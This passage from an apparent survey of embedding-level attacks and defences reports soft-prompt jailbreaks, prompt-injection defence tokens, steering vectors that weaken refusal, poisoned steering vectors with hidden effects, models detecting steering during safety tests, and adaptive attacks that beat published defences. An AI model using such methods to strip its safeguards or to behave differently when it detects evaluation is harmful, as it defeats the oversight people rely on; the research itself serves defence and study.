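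The comparison with fine-tuning may matter more, because anyone who has a model's weights can also retrain it. Schwinn and colleagues optimised one universal soft prompt on about 130 harmful requests and tested it on the rest of the dataset. It succeeded 93.6% of the time after 90 steps. Fine-tuning the model to remove its safety training succeeded 88.8% of the time after 50 steps, and the soft prompt had matched that rate after 30. The soft prompt also used less memory and needed no examples of harmful answers. Longer soft prompts weren't always better. On Vicuna, adding embeddings lowered the universal attack's success rate from 87.1% to 71.2%.

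Newer models remain vulnerable. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2026) tested the soft prompt attack and an improved version of the GCG text attack on six open models. The researchers made 20 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful on a request if any reply was harmful. Claude Opus 4.6 classified the replies, and the researchers checked every one it marked as harmful.

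| Model | No attack | Optimised text | Soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 44% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13% | 78% | 95% |
| Phi-4-mini | 16% | 65% | 75% |
| GLM-4-9B | 56% | 77% | 88% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 99% | 95% | 70% |

The first three rows are the informative ones. SmolLM3 and Mistral complied with nearly everything before any attack, and the soft prompt only lowered Mistral's compliance. On the models that usually refuse, the soft prompt beat optimised text by 10 to 17 points. That lead is modest, and the text attack took about 12 minutes per request, so the main advantage of embeddings over text is probably speed. Dubey and colleagues were promoting a rival attack and had little reason to tune this one, so a determined attacker might exceed the 58% they reported on Llama 3.1. The largest of the six models has only 9 billion parameters,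 and the results may not hold for much larger open models.

The attacker does need the target model's own weights, because soft prompts made on one model mostly fail on independently trained models, as Gupta and colleagues found.

### Five embeddings against prompt injection

The defender is in a better position with prompt injection because they can use embeddings, while the attacker can only plant text in outside material and cannot remove the defence.

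Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, designed a soft prompt to protect models from prompt injection. The model's provider trains five embeddings and releases them as special tokens in the vocabulary. A developer puts them in front of the input when the model reads untrusted material, and leaves them out otherwise. The weights don't change, so without the tokens the model behaves exactly as before.

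The provider chooses the embeddings t to minimise

−log p(y | [t; x])

where x is the whole input and y is the right response. The training data consisted of 51,000 ordinary instructions. Half stayed as they were, and the other half had an injected instruction added in one of two styles. For y, Chen, Wang and colleagues used the undefended model's own response to the clean version. The embeddings thus learn to make the model answer as if the injection weren't there, without changing its usual style. Training took an hour on four graphics processors.

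The next table gives averages over four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. TaskTracker has 31,000 examples with varied injections. In AlpacaFarm the injection is an instruction to print "Hacked!", and in InjecAgent it is meant to make an agent call a malicious tool. StruQ uses the same kind of data and the same loss, but retrains all the model's weights.

| Defence | TaskTracker | InjecAgent | AlpacaFarm, hand-written | AlpacaFarm, optimised |
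|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 26.6% | 74.6% | 95.2% |
| Written warning after the instruction | 27.2% | 33.3% | 58.5% | 97.9% |
| Instruction repeated after the data | 11.0% | 12.8% | 68.4% | 99.8% |
| DefensiveTokens | 0.24% | 5.2% | 1.7% | 48.8% |
| StruQ | 0.20% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 28.8% |

The five embeddings, which contain roughly 20,000 numbers, protect against hand-written injections nearly as well as retraining billions of weights, and far better than a written warning. The gap between the embeddings and retraining is wider on InjecAgent, whose long agent prompts differ from the training data. Most of the successful attacks on that benchmark were against Qwen2.5, where 15.8% of attacks succeeded.

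For the optimised attack, Chen, Wang and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the five embeddings. The attacker ran the model with them in place and used GCG to find a text suffix that would make it answer "Hacked". This is the right test for an open model whose provider publishes the tokens. The attack succeeded 48.8% of the time on average, ranging from 24.6% on Llama 3.1 to 73.6% on Qwen2.5. It also worked on models whose weights had all been retrained, but less often. The claim that the tokens are comparable to retraining therefore holds mainly for injections written by hand.

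The tokens reduced ordinary performance only slightly. GPT-4o, acting as judge, compared each model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo and preferred the model's 29.8% of the time without the tokens and 29.7% with them. On a second set of instructions, with a weaker reference model, the rate fell from 52.3% to 51.1%. Chen, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the tokens affect performance on other kinds of test.

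The training settings matter much more. On Llama 3.1, making the learning rate ten times smaller raised the success rate of hand-written attacks from 0.5% to 23.6%. Putting the five tokens at the end of the input stopped every hand-written attack, but the judge then preferred the model's answers only 5.1% of the time, down from 28.5%.

The learned embeddings are much larger than those of real words. On Llama 3.1, the absolute values in a defensive token add up to 4,332 on average, compared with 34 for an average word in the vocabulary and 47 for the largest. Most of that size was there before training, because the tokens started as random numbers with a standard deviation of one, and the absolute values of 4,096 such numbers add up to about 3,270. A large starting size seems to help the optimisation, but five tokens that started from the embedding of a blank space still cut the success rate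 of hand-written attacks to 2.4%. Chen, Wang and colleagues see the size of the learned embeddings as a hint that no real tokens could do the same job, but it is weak evidence of how far from words a defence has to be.

DefensiveTokens don't address jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker. On an open model, such a user could simply leave them out.

### A reminder in the middle of an answer

A deployer that runs the model itself can keep a soft prompt in place even when its users are hostile. Tang, Xin and colleagues (2025) built a defence for this case in *The Safety Reminder*. They had noticed that VLMs under attack sometimes begin a harmful answer, then warn about it or refuse to continue. They inserted a soft prompt into the answer to make the model refuse earlier.

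Each harmful training example consists of a request q, the beginning of a harmful answer r, four trainable embeddings s and a refusal y. The embeddings minimise

−log p(y | q, r, s)

so they learn to make the model stop after it has started to comply. In the harmless examples, the embeddings interrupt a good answer at a random point, and the model has to carry on with the rest of it. A small classifier learns at the same time to tell harmful from harmless cases by the model's activations. When the system is in use, the classifier checks the answer every 16 tokens, and the system inserts the embeddings only if the estimated probability of harm exceeds 90%.

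Tang and colleagues compared this with an ordinary soft prompt, trained on the same data but placed before the request. The first results column is an average over three sets of harmful requests, and the second is an average over adversarial image attacks at three strengths. MM-Vet tests mixed skills on harmless images.

| Model | Defence | Harmful requests | Adversarial images | MM-Vet | Harmless requests refused |
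|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 76.1% | 94.2% | 31.4 | 0.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Soft prompt before the request | 3.9% | 61.8% | 35.5 | 3.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Safety Reminder | 3.2% | 3.6% | 31.0 | 1.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 19.9% | 95.4% | 59.0 | 1.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Soft prompt before the request | 0.2% | 53.0% | 31.3 | 17.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Safety Reminder | 0.7% | 7.9% | 55.8 | 4.6% |

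Both soft prompts stop nearly all plain harmful requests. Only the reminder also stops most of the adversarial images, perhaps because such an image works by getting the model to start complying, and the reminder comes after that point. The reminder also reduces a capable model's performance much less. The soft prompt before the request cut Qwen2-VL's MM-Vet score almost in half, while the reminder lowered it by about three points. Generation slowed by about 10%.

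The refusal rate understates the classifier's errors. The classifier wrongly flagged about 55 of 400 harmless prompts, based on the accuracy figures that Tang and colleagues give for LLaVA, but the model refused under 2% of harmless requests in the separate refusal test. This is probably because the harmless half of the training teaches the model to carry on after a needless reminder. Without that half, LLaVA's MM-Vet score fell to 28.7.

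The defence's weak point is that it depends entirely on the classifier. Tang and colleagues made their adversarial images with the method of Qi and colleagues, which doesn't account for the reminder. An adversarial image that also kept the classifier's estimate below 90% would prevent the reminder from appearing. Tang and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't test optimised text such as GCG suffixes.

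### Using the attack to test a model

Attacks on embeddings can also help developers test whether a model has lost an ability or merely stopped showing it. For example, they can check machine unlearning, which edits a model so that it no longer gives out certain information.

Schwinn and colleagues tested embedding attacks on a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had edited to forget Harry Potter. They wrote 55 questions about the books. The original model answered 34.5% correctly and the edited one 3.6%. With the best attack, the edited model's score rose to 30.9%, but this isn't directly comparable with the original model's score. Under attack, a question counted as answered if the right answer appeared in any of many attempts, whereas the original model had one attempt per question. Sampling 100 answers to each question from the edited model without an attack reached 27.8%. So the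 information was still in the edited model, but the attack recovered only 3.1 percentage points more than repeated sampling did.

A more basic objection is that a soft prompt might supply the information it seems to recover. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested this with facts about invented authors, which no model could know without special training. They optimised soft prompts to draw out the exact text. On Llama 2, they needed an average of 2.95 embeddings for a model trained on the facts, between 3.06 and 3.40 for models that had unlearned them by seven different methods, and 3.07 for a model that had never seen them. None of the differences was statistically significant. An auditor using this test would wrongly conclude that the model that had never seen the facts knew them.

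They then asked for strings of random characters. A single embedding could make the model produce a string of 150 characters, and ten embeddings could produce more than 400. One embedding has more than enough room for the information in the shorter string. It consists of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total, while 150 characters, each drawn from 94 possibilities, contain about 980 bits.

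Chen, Xu and colleagues conclude that these attacks are too powerful to serve as an audit. That seems right for their version, which optimises for the answer itself. Schwinn and colleagues had used affirmative replies that omitted the answer as targets. They also optimised one attack on a quarter of the Harry Potter questions and tested it on the rest, where it still recovered 28.6% of the answers. The soft prompt can't have supplied those answers, because it wasn't optimised on those questions. An audit like this can work if the auditor also runs the attack on a model that never learned the material, to measure how many answers could come from guessing.

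Similarly, if a soft prompt that only encourages agreement leads a safety-trained model to give correct instructions for something dangerous, the training hid the ability without removing it. The auditor has to check that the instructions are correct, which Schwinn and colleagues did not do. A failed attack is only weak evidence that the ability is gone, since a better attack might succeed.

### Training against embedding attacks

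Developers can also put the attack inside the training process. In adversarial training, an inner search finds the change δ to the embedded request e that does the most harm, and an outer step adjusts the model's weights θ so that it refuses anyway:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(e + δ), refusal) ]

The limit ε keeps the altered request close to the original. *LocalAlign* (2026) estimates that building GCG attacks into training against prompt injection takes more than 10,000 times as much compute as normal training. Xhonneux and colleagues searched among embeddings instead, which takes far less.

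*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a partial explanation of why training against small shifts in embeddings can help against jailbreaks made of real words. For a simplified transformer, the paper derives an upper bound on the model's error under attacks on its original input. The bound gets smaller as the shifts allowed during training get larger. The result is for a toy model, but it fits the experiments in which such training made real models harder to jailbreak with text.

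What the model learns may be shallow, though. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that a model can do well in adversarial training, and look perfectly safe in ordinary tests, by always opening with a refusal. It may never have learned to stop if something gets it past that opening. The Safety Reminder deals with this situation from outside the model, and *Adversarial Self-Distillation* asks whether training can teach a model to stop on its own.

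For open models, training has a clear advantage over a defensive soft prompt because the protection is in the weights. An attacker can't remove it just by leaving out the prompt, although they could still try to fine-tune it away.

### Can anyone read a soft prompt?

A developer who adopts a provider's defensive tokens receives thousands of numbers and a description of what they do. Lester and colleagues looked up the word nearest to each embedding, but this method doesn't show what the whole prompt means, so the developer can't use it to check the description. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) describes the result as "inscrutable gibberish", and replacing the soft prompt with its nearest words removes all of the performance improvement.

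Nearest words can also be misleading. Research since *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) has shown that a soft prompt can perform a task well while its nearest words form arbitrary text or even describe a contradictory task. Someone could therefore make a harmful soft prompt whose nearest words read like a harmless instruction.

Other methods use a model to describe the soft prompt. InSPEcT, from *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (2024), copies the activations that a soft prompt produces into a second run of the model, which then generates a description of the task. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) made soft prompts for 539 language tasks and trained a version of Llama 3.1 to produce each task's written instructions from the soft prompt alone.

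To see whether the translations were informative, Kongsomjit and colleagues used them as prompts on 96 new tasks. The original soft prompts scored about 0.7 on a measure of overlap with the correct answers. The translations scored 0.22, or 32% of that, and InSPEcT's descriptions scored 13% of it. The translator is better than 32% suggests, because the correct written instructions did only slightly better than its translations. This shows that most of a soft prompt's effect isn't in the task description. They say that their translator can describe the task but not how the soft prompt gets the model to do it.

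Some of the translations are also fluent but wrong. The translator described a soft prompt for rating the sentiment of sentences, from "terrible" to "great", as one for sorting them into invitations, calls to retweet and other information. A reader could not tell from the description that it was false. Each translator probably works only for soft prompts made on one base model, so auditors would need to train one for every model they check.

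For a safety audit, the bigger gap is that the translator was trained on soft prompts that each did one openly described task. A provider's tokens might block injections as promised but also make the model recommend a particular product when a certain topic comes up. Kongsomjit and colleagues did not test prompts with a second, hidden purpose, and a translation could easily describe the first purpose correctly but omit the second.

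## Is activation steering a more reliable control than an optimised input?

Activation steering is easier to adjust than an optimised input, but the evidence doesn't show it is more reliable. Its effects vary between models and requests, and a vector made for one purpose can change how a model handles harmful requests. In one test, a vector meant to stop Llama 3 from refusing harmless requests raised its compliance with harmful ones from 2% to 38.5%. Steering has worked best as a defence against adversarial images. One method cut their average success rate on Qwen2-VL from 71% to 11%, but the rate was 62% when the attacker optimised the images against the defence.

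### Adjustable strength and conditional use

An optimised image or soft prompt has to produce the desired activations indirectly, and there may be no input that produces them exactly. A deployer that runs its own model can edit the activations directly. Steering replaces the activations h with h′ = h + αv, and the deployer can change the strength α from one request to the next or set it to zero. To change the strength of an image's effect, the deployer would usually have to optimise a new image. Steering also adds almost no delay, since the model only has to add a vector at one or a few layers.

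The useful range of strengths is limited, however. In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) found that steered text showed a concept such as happiness most clearly at about 40% of the maximum strength they tried. At that strength the text had already lost about a quarter of its normal fluency, and at higher strengths it became incoherent. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model gave incoherent answers 55% of the time at their highest strength.

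Adding the same vector to every request also affects the harmless ones, so a vector that promotes refusal makes the model refuse more of those too. A deployer can reduce this problem by steering only when the activations look harmful. Sivakumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) went further in *SteerVLM* and trained a small network, 0.14% of the size of the VLM, to choose the adjustment for each input.

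### How reliably does a vector work?

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) cites Tan and colleagues (2024) for evidence that steering vectors vary widely in their effects and generalise poorly to inputs unlike the examples used to build them. It also cites AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues (2025) that compares steering with simpler methods, as a reason to question whether steering has any advantage over a written prompt.

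Work from 2026 mostly confirms these doubts. *SteerCheck* (2026) describes steering vectors as brittle when prompts change and variable across models and methods. It also cites a finding that switching only the source of the activations can change whether a vector works. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) examines whether a developer could predict a vector's success before using it. It hypothesises that a vector works better when the activations from the two contrasting sets of examples are well separated.

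In Phute and Balakrishnan's VISOR experiments, whether steering outperformed prompting depended on how the steering was tuned. A one-sentence system prompt raised LLaVA-1.5's refusal score more than one steering vector did, but less than another that used different layers and strengths. A developer who tried only one setting could have concluded that steering was better or that prompting was, depending on the setting.

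Steering also seems poorly suited to dictating exact content. Rivera and Africa paired 150 factual questions with plausible wrong answers and steered five models towards those answers. The models gave the chosen wrong answer only 14% to 33% of the time, averaged over six steering strengths. Each model's best strength would presumably do better, but these rates are far below that of Bailey and colleagues, whose optimised image made a VLM produce a chosen sentence nearly every time. The difference makes sense because they optimised the image for the exact words, while a typical steering vector is only an average difference between two sets of activations.

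A working vector also doesn't necessarily show how the model produces the behaviour. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trained several kinds of steering to reproduce the activations that a written prompt causes. Some methods succeeded with vectors that pointed in quite different directions, so a developer can't assume that any one of these vectors shows what the prompt does inside the model.

### Steering VLMs away from harmful answers

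The most developed defensive use of steering in VLMs is ASTRA, which Wang, Wang and Zhang introduced in *Steering Away from Harm* (2024). They started with 16 adversarial images that made a model comply with harmful requests. They repeatedly hid random parts of each image to estimate which visual tokens contributed most to the compliance. For each image, they then took the difference between the model's activations with and without those tokens. The average of these differences is a vector v that points towards harmful answers.

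ASTRA subtracts this vector while the model writes its answer, by an amount that depends on the activation h:

h′ = h − α · max(0, c) · ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here c is the cosine of the angle between v and h − h₀, where h₀ is the average activation over many ordinary inputs. ASTRA pushes the activation back only when c is positive, meaning that h differs from the average in the harmful direction. It subtracts the average because the activations for all inputs lie in roughly the same direction from zero, which makes harmful and harmless ones hard to tell apart by their angles. Without this step, attacks on Qwen2-VL succeeded about 50% of the time on average, compared with 11% for the full method.

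Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models*, tried to avoid disturbing harmless requests in another way. Their method, NullSteer, computes

h′ = h + λMPh

The matrix P removes the part of h that lies in the space occupied by a sample of harmless activations. The matrix M converts the rest into a push towards refusal, and λ sets the strength of that push. If h lies in the harmless space, Ph is zero and NullSteer leaves the activation unchanged. This guarantee depends on the sample, so NullSteer could still affect a harmless request that differs from the sampled ones.

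The next table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded with adversarial images, averaged over four settings for the maximum pixel change, from 16/255 to unlimited. In the last column, the attacker knew the model, the vector and the steering rule, and optimised the images with ASTRA in place.

| Model | No defence | Refusal vector made from text | ASTRA | NullSteer | ASTRA, informed attacker |
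|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 48.6% | 19.1% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 18.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 54.3% | 22.0% | 10.4% | 8.4% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71.5% | 33.9% | 11.2% | 9.5% | 61.6% |

ASTRA's effect comes from the direction of its vector, since a random vector left the rate on Qwen2-VL at 69%. NullSteer beat ASTRA by only about two requests in a test of 110, too few to show that it is better. Against an informed attacker, ASTRA still gave MiniGPT-4 considerable protection but gave Qwen2-VL, the most recent of the three models, very little. In a similar test of NullSteer on MiniGPT-4 by Zhu and colleagues, the attack succeeded 19.3% of the time at a limit of 64/255, compared with 49.1% without a defence.

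ASTRA reduced ordinary performance slightly, lowering Qwen2-VL's MM-Vet score from 49.1 to 48.7 and LLaVA-1.5's from 32.6 to 30.6. It didn't increase refusals on a set of safe requests that resemble harmful ones, and it slowed generation by at most 2%.

ASTRA gave less protection against harmful requests that don't rely on adversarial pixels. When the harmful words appeared as text inside a picture, it reduced attack success on Qwen2-VL only from 38.8% to 33.8%. Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models via Causal Discovery*, tested a broader method called CARE. It looks for several harmful directions, and does so separately for visual and text tokens. In outline, it compares how activations vary across harmful and harmless inputs and finds the directions u with the largest ratio

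uᵀC_m u / uᵀC_b u

where C_m and C_b are the covariance matrices of the harmful and harmless activations. CARE then removes most of each activation's component along these directions, in the middle layers where Fu and colleagues found that harmful and harmless inputs were easiest to separate.

On Qwen2.5-VL, CARE reduced attack success from 20.0% to 6.6% on the JailbreakV benchmark and from 36.3% to 8.7% on MM-SafetyBench, while ASTRA left the rates at 12.3% and 15.6%. For adversarial images with changes of up to 64/255, CARE cut the rate from 73.2% to 10.7%. It needed both text and visual directions to do this, since the rate was 30.2% with the text directions alone and 27.5% with the visual ones alone. The model's MM-Vet score fell by about 6%, a larger loss than ASTRA caused on Qwen2-VL. The main results for CARE don't cover an attacker who optimises images against it, so they don't show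 whether it would resist such an attacker better than ASTRA.

These defences don't clearly outperform optimised inputs. The soft prompt that Tang and colleagues inserted into a model's answer also stopped most adversarial images on Qwen2-VL, although the undefended rates in the two studies differ too much for a close comparison. One advantage of steering is that it takes little compute to set up, since ASTRA needs no training beyond making and analysing its 16 images.

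### Vectors that weaken safety by accident

A deployer might also use steering for reasons unrelated to safety, such as getting answers in a fixed format. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, tested two such uses on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B. They made a compliance vector from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with the openings of a refusal and a helpful answer. They made a second vector by comparing requests with and without an instruction to answer in JSON, a machine-readable data format.

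Both vectors had their intended effects. The compliance vector reduced refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1% on Gemma, from 9% to 6% on Llama 2 and from 2% to 0% on Llama 3. The JSON vector increased the share of valid JSON answers by 6 to 13 percentage points.

Xiong and colleagues then gave the models 400 harmful requests without any jailbreak. The compliance vector raised Llama 3's rate of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5%. This far outweighs the vector's benefit on that model, which was two fewer refusals per 100 harmless requests. The JSON vector raised Llama 2's rate from 0% to 11.5%. A vector designed to reduce refusals would be expected to reduce them for harmful requests too. The JSON result is more worrying for deployers because the vector's goal doesn't suggest a safety risk.

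Steering also made existing attacks stronger, although the attackers had no access to the vectors. An automated attack called CoP, which rewrites a request until the model complies, succeeded on 77% of requests to the original Llama 2. The rate rose to 95% with the compliance vector and 88.8% with the JSON vector. The compliance vector also raised the success rates of two other attacks, from 10% to 20% and from 20% to 34%. The JSON vector added only two or three successes out of 50 to those attacks. The highest success rate reached was 99%, which the introduction to *Steering Externalities* describes as an increase of up to 99%, but the actual increases were much smaller.

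A simple model shows how a formatting vector could have this effect. Suppose that the model refuses when a score w · h, computed from its activation h, exceeds some threshold. Steering replaces h with h + αv, so the score becomes

w · h + αw · v

If w · v is negative, steering lowers the score of every request by the same amount, so harmful requests that were just above the threshold fall below it. A steering vector for JSON can do this with only a small negative component along w. Jailbreaks that had narrowly failed would then work, which fits the CoP results.

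Xiong and colleagues found some support for this account. Steering changed the model's word probabilities most in the first few tokens of the answer, where a model usually starts to refuse or comply. They also plotted the activations in two dimensions using t-SNE, and about 60% of the steered harmful requests fell on the harmless side of a dividing line. This is weaker evidence because t-SNE can distort the distances between points.

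### How much does overlap with refusal explain?

Li and colleagues tested the role of refusal more directly. They estimated a refusal direction r by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. They then made steering vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, using the method of Panickssery and colleagues. The experiments used Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and four versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

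The vectors typically changed the success rate of plain harmful requests by less than 15 percentage points. With two simple jailbreak templates, the changes were much larger, from a 57-point rise to a 50-point fall. A vector for sycophancy generally made models easier to jailbreak, while vectors for cooperating with other AI systems and for opposing LGBTQ rights made them harder to jailbreak. The name of a trait is therefore a poor guide to its effect on safety. The vector against LGBTQ rights also made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests.

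The angle between a vector and the refusal direction predicted the vector's effect much better. In five of the six models, the cosine similarity between v and r explained at least 85% of the variation in the vectors' effect on one jailbreak. Vectors pointing away from refusal increased the jailbreak's success, and those pointing towards refusal reduced it. Judging by the statistics, Li and colleagues had only about nine vectors per model, but the pattern was similar in all five models and absent only in the smallest, Qwen 3B.

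If the overlap causes the problem, removing it should help. Li and colleagues subtracted the part of each vector that lies along the refusal direction:

v⊥ = v − (v · r̂)r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length one. This reduced the average effect on attack success by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. On Qwen 14B, for instance, the average change under one jailbreak fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points. The overlap is therefore useful for spotting risky vectors, but removing it leaves most of the risk in place.

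Li and colleagues offer two explanations for this. Refusal may depend on several directions, so a vector that avoids one can still interfere with the others. Later layers may also turn the edited activation back into one that affects refusal. Xiong and colleagues included harmful requests in the examples used to make the compliance vector, and report that this weakened the side effect in preliminary tests while keeping the benefit.

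### A vector with a hidden second effect

People also share steering vectors, and the example sets used to make them, as they do open models. In *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker could exploit this by slightly rewording harmless-looking examples. The changes can tilt the resulting vector so that it suppresses refusal while still performing its advertised function. The attacker needs access to the weights of the model the vector is for, but never has to interact with the person who uses the vector.

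The tests used Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with vectors for answering in Spanish, in French, in lowercase or with bold text. With the poisoned vectors, the models gave harmful answers to 20% to 55% of harmful requests, 19 to 51 percentage points more than with clean vectors. On harmless requests, the poisoned vectors produced the advertised style about as often as the clean ones, and sometimes more often, so a user who tried one on ordinary requests would see it working normally. Recomputing the vector from the examples wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the attacker changed the examples themselves.

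Removing the refusal direction worked much better here than it did for Li and colleagues. It eliminated about 82% of the increase in harmful answers on average and changed the advertised behaviour by at most 9 points. This is probably because the attacker had tilted the vector towards suppressing refusal along that one direction, so subtracting the direction removed most of what the attacker had added. The poisoned vectors had cosine similarities between 0.22 and 0.59 with the direction, while the clean ones had almost no overlap with it.

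Aidakhmetov and colleagues also tested an attacker who tried to keep the overlap small enough to avoid detection. On the one combination of model and style they tried, this attacker regained at most 9% of the lost effect. But the attacker still targeted the same direction. Li and colleagues' results suggest that vectors can weaken refusal in other ways, so an attack that used those might survive the subtraction.

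### Can a model tell that someone is steering it?

Rivera and Africa describe steering as a common tool in safety evaluations, where researchers use it to bring out behaviour that a model doesn't normally show. Researchers usually assume that the model can't detect the intervention. If it could, it might change its behaviour in response, and the test would be weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

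Some models can sometimes detect steering. In experiments reported in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers told Claude models that someone might inject "thoughts" into their activations, then in some trials added a vector for a concept such as text in capital letters. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time when the vector was added at a suitable layer and strength. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) puts their false-alarm rate at roughly zero.

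How often a model reports being steered can depend heavily on the prompt. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek et al., 2026) studied a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that almost always denied that anyone had injected a concept. Giving it a document beforehand that argued AI introspection is possible raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, and its false alarm rate by only 0.6 percentage points. The model's internal activations contained signs of detection even when its answers did not, and the final layers weakened these signs. A model's denial is therefore poor evidence that it has no information about the steering.

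A "yes" can also be misleading. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that steering could make Llama-3.1-8B more likely to answer "yes" to any question, including whether humans can breathe underwater, so an apparent detection may be only a general bias towards agreement. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found that detection rates in five open models varied considerably with the concept and were sensitive to the wording of the task. Strong steering also makes answers incoherent, and *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) excludes incoherent answers from its detection rates, so those rates describe only the cases in which the model could still answer sensibly.

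Training can make detection much more dependable. Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven models to report injected concepts and tested them on 121 concepts that weren't in the training data. The best, a Qwen 2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, improved its detection rate from 7.9% to 95.5%. It named the right concept 71.2% of the time and raised no false alarms on requests without steering. The weakest of the seven reached a detection rate of only 43.3%.

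The models learned to detect a fairly narrow range of vectors. In tests on Gemma 2 9B, detection worked for vectors similar in direction to the training vectors, even if a different method had produced them. For vectors in other directions, detection rates were only 0% to 9%. A developer who relied on such a model to detect tampering would miss many possible interventions.

Detecting the steering didn't help the models resist it either. After the training, the Qwen model gave the wrong answers it was steered toward on 34.8% of factual questions, up from 21.2%. Part of the reason is that the original model often produced nonsense at high steering strengths, while the trained one stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The training also raised the model's compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 23% without any steering. For now, detection is mainly a problem for researchers who rely on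 steering in their tests, and it gives deployers little protection against hostile vectors.

### Vectors that work across text and images

Zeng and colleagues asked whether a vector made from text could steer a model's images, and whether one made from images could steer its text. They tested UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, three models that each produce text and images with the same weights. For each of eight concepts, such as happy versus sad or clean versus dirty, they collected 100 pairs of contrasting sentences and 100 pairs of contrasting images. They averaged the differences in activations to get one vector from each kind of data, then added each vector to the model's activations while it generated text or images.

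Transfer here is the effect of a vector made in the other medium divided by the effect of one made in the same medium. In UniAR's middle layers, transfer was 84% from text to images and 74% from images to text. Across all three models, the averages were 104% and 68%, respectively. In two of the models, vectors made from images were weak even at steering images, so the 104% doesn't mean that text vectors were exceptionally good. Left versus right was the only concept that almost completely failed to transfer both from text to images and from images to text.

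The transfer is surprising because the models' activations for text and images are far apart. In UniAR, the average activation for happy images was more than ten times closer to the average for sad images than to the average for happy sentences. But a steering vector contains only the difference from sad to happy, and that difference had a fairly similar direction in text and images (cosine similarity 0.47).

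Side effects can cross between media too. A vector for formal language made UniAR draw people in more formal clothes. One for switching from English to French produced ornate, old-fashioned French scenes and made people look more feminine, though nothing in the example sentences specified the latter. Conversely, a vector for low image resolution made the model's text shorter and less certain. A deployer that steers such a model's writing style would need to check its pictures as well.

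Zeng and colleagues expect safety steering to carry over from text to images too, but none of their concepts concerned safety. The closest evidence comes from VLMs, which read images but don't generate them. ASTRA's vector, made entirely from adversarial images, also worked against the GCG text attack, cutting its success rate from 92.7% to 14.6% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 81.8% to 30.9% on Qwen2-VL. Refusal vectors made from text gave weaker protection against adversarial images, though Wang and colleagues applied them without ASTRA's conditional rule, which may partly explain the difference. CARE needed directions from both text and images to work well. A deployer with a safety vector made from one medium therefore has reason to try it on the other, but not to assume it will protect equally well there.

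## Do the defences hold when the attacker knows about them?

Most defences stop far fewer attacks once the attacker designs against them. In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* described new attacks on 12 defences for text models. Most of these defences had let almost nothing through in their developers' own tests, but the new attacks beat most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. Image defences have held up better so far, though their own developers ran most of the tests. One defence from 2026 let through about 1% of jailbreak images that were not designed to beat it, but 19% to 32% of those optimised against it.

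### Why a fixed set of attacks says little

A fixed test takes attacks that someone has already made, usually against the undefended model, and counts how many still work. A defence D changes what the model computes from f(x) to f(D(x)). An image tuned to the first calculation may fail on the second even if D is crude. An informed attacker includes D in the search and looks for the change δ that minimises

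L(f(D(x + δ)), y)

If D rounds numbers, as JPEG compression does, the attacker can replace it with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. If D is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many draws. So the fixed test measures how many old attacks still work, but a deployer needs to know how hard it is to find a new one that works against D.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from PRAC, earlier work on agents that shop online. Saving pictures as JPEGs cut an attack's success rate on Qwen3-VL from 93.3% to 21.6%, but optimising the attack through the compression raised it back to 53.3%. JPEG therefore stopped fewer than half of the otherwise successful attacks when the attacker planned for it, rather than the roughly three-quarters that the first test suggested.

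### Twelve defences for text

The next table gives the results from *The Attacker Moves Second*.

| Defence | How it works | Success of the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark untrusted text, or repeat the user's request after it | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective text prompt found by gradient search | 96% to 98% |
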